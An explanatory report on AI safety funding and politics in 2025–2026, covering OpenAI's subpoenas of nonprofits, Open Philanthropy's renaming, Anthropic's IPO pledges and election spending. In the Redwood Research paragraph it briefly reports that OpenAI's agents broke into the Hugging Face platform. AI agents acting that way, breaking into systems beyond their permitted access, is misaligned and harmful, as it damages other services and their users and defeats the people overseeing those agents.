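OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". That is a fair question for a group that lobbies on AI, but it would be awkward for one that relied on Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021.

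### Was it a routine request?

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad requests and then negotiate them down. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to match the bill to other standards.

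Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics while California was still debating SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI from much of the law.

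Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the recipients, disputed Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. Encode was not a party to Musk's case but had filed a "friend of the court" brief on whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Page said companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for doing that. The brief stated who had paid for it but did not list all of Encode's donors, so Kwon could still be right that the group's funding was not fully public.

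More damagingly, Page pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, they had campaigned against the restructuring, and Page noted that all four groups had publicly criticized Musk. Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project because the group was new and had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about its funding. By that standard, OpenAI could have subpoenaed almost anyone who opposed its plans.

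The breadth of the requests troubled people outside the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the information would be relevant. In August a judge had already said the court was reconsidering its decision to let OpenAI investigate Musk's acquisition efforts, because the company was seeking so much material. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. None of this establishes what OpenAI's executives intended. The technology journalist Timothy Lee, who had never heard of a company behaving this way, thought they might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them.

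### What the subpoenas cost

Encode objected and gave OpenAI no documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote that the evidence-gathering stage of the case had closed with most of the company's questions unanswered. Johnston's lawyers told him that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI wanted. SB 53 passed despite the subpoenas. In October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that the groups had campaigned against, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

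Unlike a hostile article, a subpoena can bring a court penalty if a group ignores it. Even a successful objection takes a lawyer's time. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin estimated had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 legal bill would have equaled at least 40% of the Midas Project's income from the year before. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

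Sacks could not audit a charity himself, but he advised a president whose administration includes the IRS and the Justice Department. A nonprofit that depends on its tax exemption has more to fear from an accusation by a White House official than from the same accusation in a newsletter, even if no investigation follows.

A large donor makes a group easier to attack as one billionaire's project, but the donor can also pay for the group's legal defense. The Midas Project had too little money to fit Sacks's description of a billion-dollar complex, but its small budget also left it poorly equipped to fight OpenAI in court.

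## November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, the same month that David Sacks accused it of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about AI. It had begun to advise donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and wanted a name and structure that would attract more of them. Its explanation of the change did not mention Sacks or any other critic. If enough other donors paid for AI work, critics could no longer accurately describe the field as one couple's project. But most of the money from other donors had so far gone to global health.

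### The stated reasons

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by the communications director who joined in summer 2024, gives the fullest account. For most of its history, the director wrote, the organization had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Many outsiders still treated the two as synonymous, which was "a fair assumption given where we started, but not quite true anymore". The old name was partly intended to keep people from identifying the project with a single partner, and it had failed to do so. A new name might show other donors that they were welcome.

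The organization also changed its name because people often confused it with better-known ones. Journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI, and potential grantees for the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy. The word "open" had also become awkward because it referred partly to a level of transparency that staff had given up as the organization grew.

The leadership team debated changing the name in February 2025 and agreed to keep it unless they found one they loved. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient", the mathematical term for a number that multiplies another quantity. "Co" suggested collaboration and "efficient" cost-effectiveness. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Alexander Berger, the chief executive, made the final decision.

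### Was there a political motive?

Coefficient Giving did not cite political attacks as a reason for the change in its naming story, its press release or Berger's essay. In *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Vox asked Berger what problem the old setup had failed to solve. He replied, "There's not a problem that it's trying to solve." He said the change fulfilled the original plan to help other donors in Tuna and Moskovitz's position.

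Politics may have mattered too. By February 2025 the organization had faced more than a year of hostile coverage and letters from Senator Cruz. Its critics relied on its association with Good Ventures, which it wanted to loosen. Being mistaken for Soros's foundation would also have been a handicap in Republican offices, even if staff minded it only because it caused confusion.

But the organization was probably not trying to hide its main donors. Both the essay and the press release named Moskovitz and Tuna, and Good Ventures relaunched its website the same day with a personal reflection from the couple. Sacks's November post came too late to prompt the decision, since staff had seen the new name at a retreat in October. A political motive is possible, but there is no direct evidence of one, and the growth in outside giving is enough to explain the change.

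InfluenceWatch hinted at a lack of openness, noting that Tuna had formed a new nonprofit, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024 and that the announcement of the new name did not mention it. The omission was probably innocent. The organization now includes a charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, so the nonprofit most likely changed its name too.

Berger has spoken more freely about effective altruism's reputation. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, observed that the organization's ties to the movement had helped make it a target for industry critics. Berger said the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits", but added that Coefficient Giving still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

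### From programs to funds

The main practical change was to turn the organization's program areas into funds that several donors could join. Coefficient Giving (2025) described the Lead Exposure Action Fund as a model when it announced the change. Before that fund opened in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on lead poisoning. A donor who had independently chosen to work on lead suggested pooling money, and 12 partners eventually committed more than $125 million. The $120 million Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress, followed in 2025.

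AI work now had a similar vehicle, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. A philanthropist who cared about AI but not about malaria or farm animals could give to that fund alone. Donors who wanted to approve each grant could instead ask for a "menu" of suitable ones. Coefficient Giving recommended this option partly for areas where it thought a wider range of funders was especially important. It invited inquiries from anyone who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year.

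These arrangements reduce dependence on the couple's money more than on Coefficient Giving's judgment. Suppose Good Ventures supplies 80% of a fund and four other donors supply 5% each. The effective number of funders is 1 ÷ (0.80² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5, but Coefficient Giving's staff still choose every grant. A donor who picks from a menu has more control, though the staff decide what goes on it.

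More money will not necessarily bring more decision-makers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of that capital was waiting on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors", so a rejection from one of them could influence many donors.

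The new donors may also be hard to identify. Each fund's web page lists only contributors "who agree to be named", so critics who rely on these lists could miss a fall in the couple's share of the funding.

### What stayed the same

Coefficient Giving kept its mission and its method of choosing causes. It expected its partnership with Good Ventures to grow "even more in the coming years", and according to the naming story, the new chapter "isn't about replacing that partnership".

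The couple's formal role did not change either. The press release quoted Tuna as chair of Good Ventures, and she also remained chair of Coefficient Giving, so new donors were joining an organization whose largest funder led its board.

The partnership has since grown a great deal. Smith reported in September 2026 that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year, and that the couple's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion it had given in total. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced new global health funding from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. This brought their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028 to $4.5 billion, roughly what Open Philanthropy had directed to all causes in its first decade.

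### How much came from other donors

In the press release announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and said it had already more than doubled that amount in 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave the final 2025 figure as over $200 million, out of total giving of over $1 billion. Berger also wrote in the letter that total giving had risen by more than 50% from 2024.

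| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total giving | About $650 million (estimated) | Over $1 billion |
| From donors other than Good Ventures | Over $100 million | Over $200 million |
| Remainder, mostly from Good Ventures | About $550 million | About $800 million |
| Outside donors' share | About 15% | About 20% |

Most of these numbers are minimums or are calculated from minimums, so the shares could be off by a few percentage points. They still show real progress for an organization that began serious work with other donors only in 2024. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025.

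The couple's giving rose by about $250 million between the two years, while outside money rose by roughly $100 million. Coefficient Giving therefore directed much more of Good Ventures' money, even though Good Ventures supplied a smaller percentage of its total giving. With Good Ventures supplying 80%, the effective number of funders cannot exceed about 1.6, however many small donors share the other 20%.

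### How much of it went to AI

Funding for the organization's AI work was probably less diversified than its overall figures suggest. The Associated Press reported in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, "mostly" to global health. One donor it interviewed, Anna McKelvey, had joined the effort against lead poisoning with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square. They preferred joint funds because they did not have to hire their own experts.

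Coefficient Giving has not published what share of its AI fund comes from outside donors. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, did not name the other philanthropists who might pay for a proposal. Coefficient Giving disclosed more about a health fund it launched in September 2026, naming two of the three backers, Good Ventures and the Livelihood Impact Fund, and describing the third as a private donor (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

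If "mostly" means more than half, less than about $150 million of the outside money went to causes other than global health over the two years. Those causes include farm animal welfare and economic growth as well as AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Even if all $150 million had gone to AI safety in 2025, outside donors would have supplied only about 38% of that year's AI safety grants.

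The real share was probably far lower. If a third of the $150 million went to AI, spread evenly over the two years, outside donors gave $25 million in 2025, or about 6% of the *Bulletin*'s $400 million total. That total may be too high, because it includes grants from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The Associated Press put all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since the beginning at a little over $580 million. If the 2025 total was $250 million instead, the outside share would be 10%.

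Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Berger's letter. Good Ventures probably paid for most of that $111 million increase, because outside money for all causes combined grew by about the same amount and most of it went to health.

Policy groups may be an exception, because some proposals that Good Ventures would refuse could go to other donors. The call for proposals let applicants choose whether Coefficient Giving could share their materials with other funders. It also described AI governance as a bipartisan issue and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum". A conservative group might therefore get a grant on Coefficient Giving's advice without taking the couple's money. But as long as the donors remain unnamed, the group would have trouble proving this to a skeptical congressional office.

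### How people received the new name

Press coverage was mostly friendly. Vox called the organization's work one of the clearest tests of what analytical philanthropy can do at scale, while describing it as "inescapably associated" with effective altruism. The Associated Press focused on the organization's offer of free advice to other wealthy donors. Tuna told its reporter that most of the organization's funding partners were not effective altruists. The press release included an endorsement from Bill Gates, who said the change could "bring other givers into neglected areas".

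Effective altruists were less enthusiastic about the name. In the EA Forum thread *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), Agnes Stenlund was wary of any name that needed "extensive reasoning to justify it", and the user MaxRa found it less memorable than the old one. Others thought it sounded nerdy. One asked whether an organization courting a few multimillionaires needed a name with broad appeal. The debate was about marketing, and a donor deciding whether to join a fund would presumably care more about its grants.

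Even some people with no complaint against the organization still think of it by its old name. A sympathetic 2026 column in BusinessDay, *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, introduced Coefficient Giving as "the organisation many of us still think of as open philanthropy".

The name change did not confuse hostile writers. Fox News and The Daily Signal used the new name when they criticized its grants. InfluenceWatch used both names in its profile and said that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna. That overstates their share in 2025, when outside donors supplied about a fifth of the giving, but it may be close to accurate for the AI grants.

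Other critics' attacks did not depend on the grantmaker's name. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about AI, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) blamed a "doomer/ Effective-Altruist network". A day earlier, a long post on X by Bass (2026) about an "Anthropic Network" had identified Good Ventures as its overwhelming funder and Moskovitz as the source of its Anthropic stock. Renaming the grantmaker could do little against an attack like that, because Moskovitz's foundation was still called Good Ventures.

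## 2025 to 2026: new donors and election money

By 2026, an AI safety group that wanted to avoid Good Ventures' money had more funders to apply to than in 2023, and staff at the AI company Anthropic were about to become major donors. Other money was going into elections, where charities are not allowed to spend. But several of the new donors had ties to Moskovitz, and to one another, that are not obvious from their names.

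### Funders besides Coefficient Giving

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was still the best-known alternative. The $34.3 million it recommended in 2025 was less than a tenth of the roughly $400 million that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* attributes to Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year. Tallinn made his fortune from Skype, not Facebook. The fund also asks several outside recommenders to assess applications, so no single program officer decides. But Tallinn has supported effective altruist causes for years and helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose cryptocurrency endowment is another source of money outside Good Ventures.

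Longview Philanthropy, based in London, advises wealthy people on their giving and runs some pooled funds. Because many of its clients pay for grants themselves, it has no single budget to compare with Tallinn's. It grew out of the effective altruism movement and has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so a donor who chooses it over Coefficient Giving will probably find that its advisers have similar priorities.

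Macroscopic Ventures, which also has roots in effective altruism, is smaller and less well known. In 2021, when it was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it committed $15 million to start a foundation for research on cooperation among AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, does not have roots in effective altruism. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 AI safety research projects, but most are at universities, so the money does little for groups that lobby Congress.

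These three donors were all early investors in Anthropic, which a map of grants wouldn't show. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor when it announced its first big investment round, for $124 million, in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Some of them may have sold their shares since, and owning stock in the same company is no evidence that they coordinate their grants. But a group that replaced Moskovitz's money with money from all three would still be taking money from early Anthropic investors.

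Humanity AI is much further from Moskovitz and effective altruism. Ten established foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Packard and the Omidyar Network, launched it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. At $100 million a year, it could in principle rival every AI safety funder except Coefficient Giving. But its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, which are closer to the concerns that Deborah Raji raised in 2023 than to human extinction. A think tank that studies loss of control over AI would therefore have a harder time getting funded than one that studies AI and jobs.

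The richest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, valued that stake at about $220 billion. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at about $130 billion. These figures imply that OpenAI was worth about $850 billion and $500 billion respectively, so the lower one probably rests on an older valuation.

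In a July debate with Alexander Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich said the OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. One of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", which Coefficient Giving also funds, and it hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease. Berger nonetheless expected the foundation to make its own decisions. It is independent of Moskovitz, but it appoints OpenAI's board, so its money would be more awkward than Good Ventures' for a watchdog like the Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

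### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. By then, the company and its people had promised a large part of their stock to charity through channels with different rules. The table shows the value of the promised stock at the offer price, using figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | When the money can move |
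|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | About $70 billion | A company that Anthropic wholly owns | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | About $66 billion | Individual employees | For most, by mid-May 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | The co-founders | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

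The co-founders' pledge is the largest and least certain. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so any founder could legally back out. The founders have not decided how much they will give in any year or to whom.

The employees' money is more certain. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the number of employees as 5,300. About half take part in the donation program, which makes roughly 2,650 donors. Anthropic matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. But the lockup, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell, lasts up to 180 days for most holders, and many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. It could end a little earlier, once Anthropic reports its results for the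 first quarter of 2027. The co-founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days.

The Public Benefit Fund may never pay for much outside safety work. Olson reported that Anthropic has named AI's effects on the labor market as one possible use and has said that much of its safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic has also ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving. That restriction would have excluded a lobbying group like the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, though a university lab could ask for the money.

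All these sums depend on the share price. TechCrunch estimated the first two channels at $156 billion on the day trading began. Canelakes recalculated that estimate two trading days later and got $144 billion. The $12 billion drop was more than Coefficient Giving has directed in total since 2014. The price then recovered. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. At that level, the first two channels would be worth nearly $200 billion. If the price reaches about $124.50, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund.

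Much of this giving will be hard to trace. Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, such as Daffy, and Reich said that wealth advisers were marketing these accounts to Anthropic's newly rich staff. The accounts keep donors' names out of public filings and set no deadline for making grants. A think tank with 40 such donors could truthfully say that no one person funds it, but a skeptical congressional office would have to rely on the think tank to say who the donors were.

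### Where the $40 billion forecast comes from

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Newspapers and nonprofits have since repeated the number as a forecast, but Berger was working through someone else's model, and the calculation is short:

- Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.
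- If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded up.

Both inputs could be badly wrong. The assets depend on the value of two volatile companies, and more than half of Ransohoff's total is the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Berger himself had warned in his July debate with Reich that the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure of $40 billion suggested. Anthropic's successful listing removed one uncertainty.

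The 10% rate is the weaker assumption. Private foundations typically pay out about 5% of their assets, the legal minimum, which would cut the total to $18.5 billion. Reich pointed out that even in earlier booms, the rich gave away only 1% to 1.5% of their total wealth a year. That measure includes money not set aside for charity, but it's still a good reason to doubt that pledges turn into grants quickly. Reich also noted that the estimate could be too low, because people who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money for later.

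The $40 billion covers all causes, from malaria to animal welfare, so only a small part would go to AI safety. But the field is small enough that even one percent, or $400 million, would change it. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 came to about that much. If the new money came from hundreds of people who made their own choices, Good Ventures' share of the field's funding would fall sharply even if the couple gave no less.

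Berger doubted that most of the new donors would follow Coefficient Giving's lead. He expected "some deference" to existing organizations like his own, "but well under 50 percent". He told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving would become, because Anthropic's donors were a collection of individuals. He rejected the idea that Coefficient Giving was turning into the "Anthropic Foundation".

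### Election money

Neither Good Ventures nor the charities it supports may campaign for candidates, so they could not respond in kind when the AI industry began to spend on elections. The industry spent mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz. As of February 2026, the super PAC planned to spend $125 million that year to elect allies who favored lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

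The best-funded group on the other side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization co-founded by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It has ties to three PACs: Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and said it wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, controls on chip exports, and no federal override of state AI laws unless Congress passed something stronger (Anthropic, 2026).

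Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The amount raised in those ten days was more than twelve times what the Center for AI Policy had needed for a full year. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the total came from other donors. The group doesn't have to name them, so Moskovitz may have given a large part of that money or none of it.

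On July 21 Anthropic gave another $20 million, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*. Anthropic now wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. It also said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement had described education and policy work but had not mentioned this restriction.

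The restriction matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy staff, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Observers have also generally treated the PACs as Anthropic's. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, described the Jobs and Democracy PAC as backed by Anthropic.

 

The two sides spent against each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, who had made regulating technology central to his campaign, while Jobs and Democracy spent about $3.5 million for him, according to White's *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. White thought the contest looked less like a policy debate than a tug-of-war between OpenAI and Anthropic. That fairly describes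 who was paying, although a rule that benefits a company can also be good policy.

Guardrails Alliance draws on a different group of backers, tech workers, and had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It opposes some Democrats as well as Republicans, and Democratic critics have warned that this could help elect people less willing to regulate AI.

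Curi reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties during the election cycle. The donors included a researcher at OpenAI and another at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He said he started giving after he saw the industry-backed Leading the Future raise money, because he didn't want politicians to fear a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

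Leading the Future also had trouble with a large donor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, canceled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The canceled gift equaled a fifth of what the super PAC had planned to spend in 2026. The group still had more than $31 million at the end of June, and by October it had supported over 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans.

### The November results

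The industry did badly in close races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together because they shared backers and staff, and put their spending at $250 million. White reported that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their candidates won every safe race, as White (2026) noted in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, but would have won without their support.

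The AI groups' largest general election bet, in South Carolina, also lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First had an obvious interest in reading them that way. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans lost regardless of who paid for their ads. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gave more weight to voters' anger about data centers, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. In October, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, had set a stricter test: candidates who took AI money and opposed regulation would have to lose, and people would have to see the money as a central reason. Several of these candidates lost, but nobody has yet shown that the money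 was the reason.

### How independent are the donors?

A group can add donors without becoming much more independent. Suppose four donors each give a think tank 25% of its budget, so its effective number of funders is 4. If three of them always follow the same adviser, the think tank depends on only two decisions, one worth 75% of its budget and the other 25%. Its effective number of funders is then 1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²), or 1.6.

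Donors who have never met can still depend on the same asset. A think tank might receive equal gifts from four donors, three of whom hold their wealth in Anthropic stock. If the stock price halves and those three cut their gifts in proportion, the think tank loses 37.5% of its income at once. The three would also share a financial interest in any law that affects Anthropic, which is the sort of link critics look for.

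The table groups funding sources by their number of donors and by those donors' ties to Moskovitz, effective altruism or an AI company.

| Source | Number of donors | Ties that limit independence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Few, with Tallinn by far the largest | Effective altruism; Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Longview Philanthropy | Many | Effective altruism; past grants from Open Philanthropy |
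| Macroscopic Ventures | Few | Effective altruism; took part in Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Schmidt Sciences | One couple | Eric Schmidt took part in Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Humanity AI | Ten foundations | Few, but its priorities lie mostly elsewhere |
| OpenAI Foundation | One | Controls OpenAI and holds its stock |
| Anthropic's staff and co-founders | Thousands | One company's stock; many have ties to effective altruism |
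| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | One | Anthropic owns it |
| Public First Action | Unknown | $40 million from Anthropic; other donors mostly unnamed |
| Guardrails Alliance | Many tech workers | Some work for AI companies |

Anthropic's staff are a large group of potential donors, but not a very independent one. They can disagree with one another and with their employer, and Berger expects many of them to ignore Coefficient Giving. But their wealth rises and falls together, and many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, as Woo noted in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. The couple's foundation has also held Anthropic shares, so the staff's money isn't entirely separate from theirs.

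Humanity AI comes closest to having both several donors and independence from the other funders, but it is also among the least likely to pay for work on catastrophic risk. The two are probably related, because people who worry about such risks enough to fund work on them often learned of them through effective altruism or a job in AI. A safety group that wants donors with neither connection therefore has to persuade people who don't yet share its main concern.

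Redwood Research shows how dependence on AI fortunes could work in practice. Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025, and after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyze the breach. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. That overstates the dependence in Redwood's existing grant, which came from a funder whose main fortune was made at Facebook. It better describes the next wave of funding, because an investigator paid by Anthropic's shareholders would have the most to lose financially if its findings frightened investors away from AI.

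## 2026: the charge moves from Moskovitz to Anthropic

Critics objected to the influence of Anthropic's shareholders well before the company went public. During 2026 they still mentioned Moskovitz but focused on Anthropic. In 2023 Politico had suggested that one donor was steering Congress. By September 2026 critics were claiming that the people who test Anthropic's models, and some of the journalists who cover them, depended on its share price. The later charge is more serious because it concerns a financial interest that records could confirm or rule out.

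### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine* in the spring of 2026. In it, the group said that a small network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion, pledged another $37.8 billion, and made more than $611 million in political gifts, 99.8% of them to Democrats.

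Coefficient Giving's grants, which the group puts at $3.9 billion, appear to make up about two-thirds of the $5.9 billion. But the $3.9 billion covers every cause it funds. The Associated Press put its AI safety giving at a little over $580 million by late 2025, about 15% of that total. Global health has received far more. In 2026, roughly half of Coefficient Giving's expected $2 billion was for health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

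The group's president, Buzzetti, ignored this distinction when he announced the report. He wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the organizations had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". Even if that total includes all $611 million in political gifts, they make up only about a tenth of it. The rest includes malaria prevention and university research, which are hard to describe as support for a party.

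The political total also depends on whose gifts the Bull Moose Project counted. Moskovitz gave $135 million, or 22% of it. The other named donors are Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; and Sam Bankman-Fried. Counting their gifts makes the network's giving to Democrats appear more than four times as large as that of Moskovitz, its central donor. The total would be evidence of an AI safety machine only if the others had given for the sake of AI policy, and wealthy Democrats have many other reasons to support their party.

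The 99.8% figure has had at least three meanings:

- In the group's summary, it is the Democratic share of the whole network's political giving.
- In Buzzetti's announcement, it is the Democratic share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.
- In a New York Post article about the report, it is the share of the candidates receiving money who were Democrats.

The three shares are very unlikely to be equal, so at least two of the descriptions are probably wrong. The figure also can't include gifts made through groups that don't disclose their donors.

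Most of the "$43 billion" has not been spent. Buzzetti attributed about $40 billion to pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate that each founder had about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. At November's offer price they were worth $112 billion, according to Pollard. The Bull Moose Project's number falls between the two because the value of the pledges rises and falls with Anthropic's. The founders have not said who will get the money, so the group was guessing when it called the money "politically aligned".

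Its claim about Moskovitz's own party giving holds up better, since it matches what other outlets have found in campaign finance records.

Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* looked at who was making the accusation. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The New York Post had quoted the head of Build American AI on the "ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" without telling readers who funds the group. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz, runs Build American AI. A marketing agency working for Build American AI had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI.

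Pixel Envy argued from motive and did not check the report's arithmetic. The Bull Moose Project argues the same way, but a group with partisan funders can still get its numbers right. The blog's more useful point was that OpenAI's backers and Anthropic's were fighting over who should write the rules, and each side was publicizing the other's donors.

### September 2026

The charge was already moving toward Anthropic before September. In August, Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, warned that stock listings would release "well over $100 billion" for causes that AI company employees favored. It also said effective altruism asks Americans "to care less about america".

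Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned loudly about AI that month. Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his administration attacked effective altruism by name.

Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, brought back his 2025 phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". Three days later, Gold (2026) described the administration in *Behind the Trump administration’s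 pro-AI meme campaign* as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Anthropic was a convenient target because it was already in a dispute with the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company had sued. Hegseth had also accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

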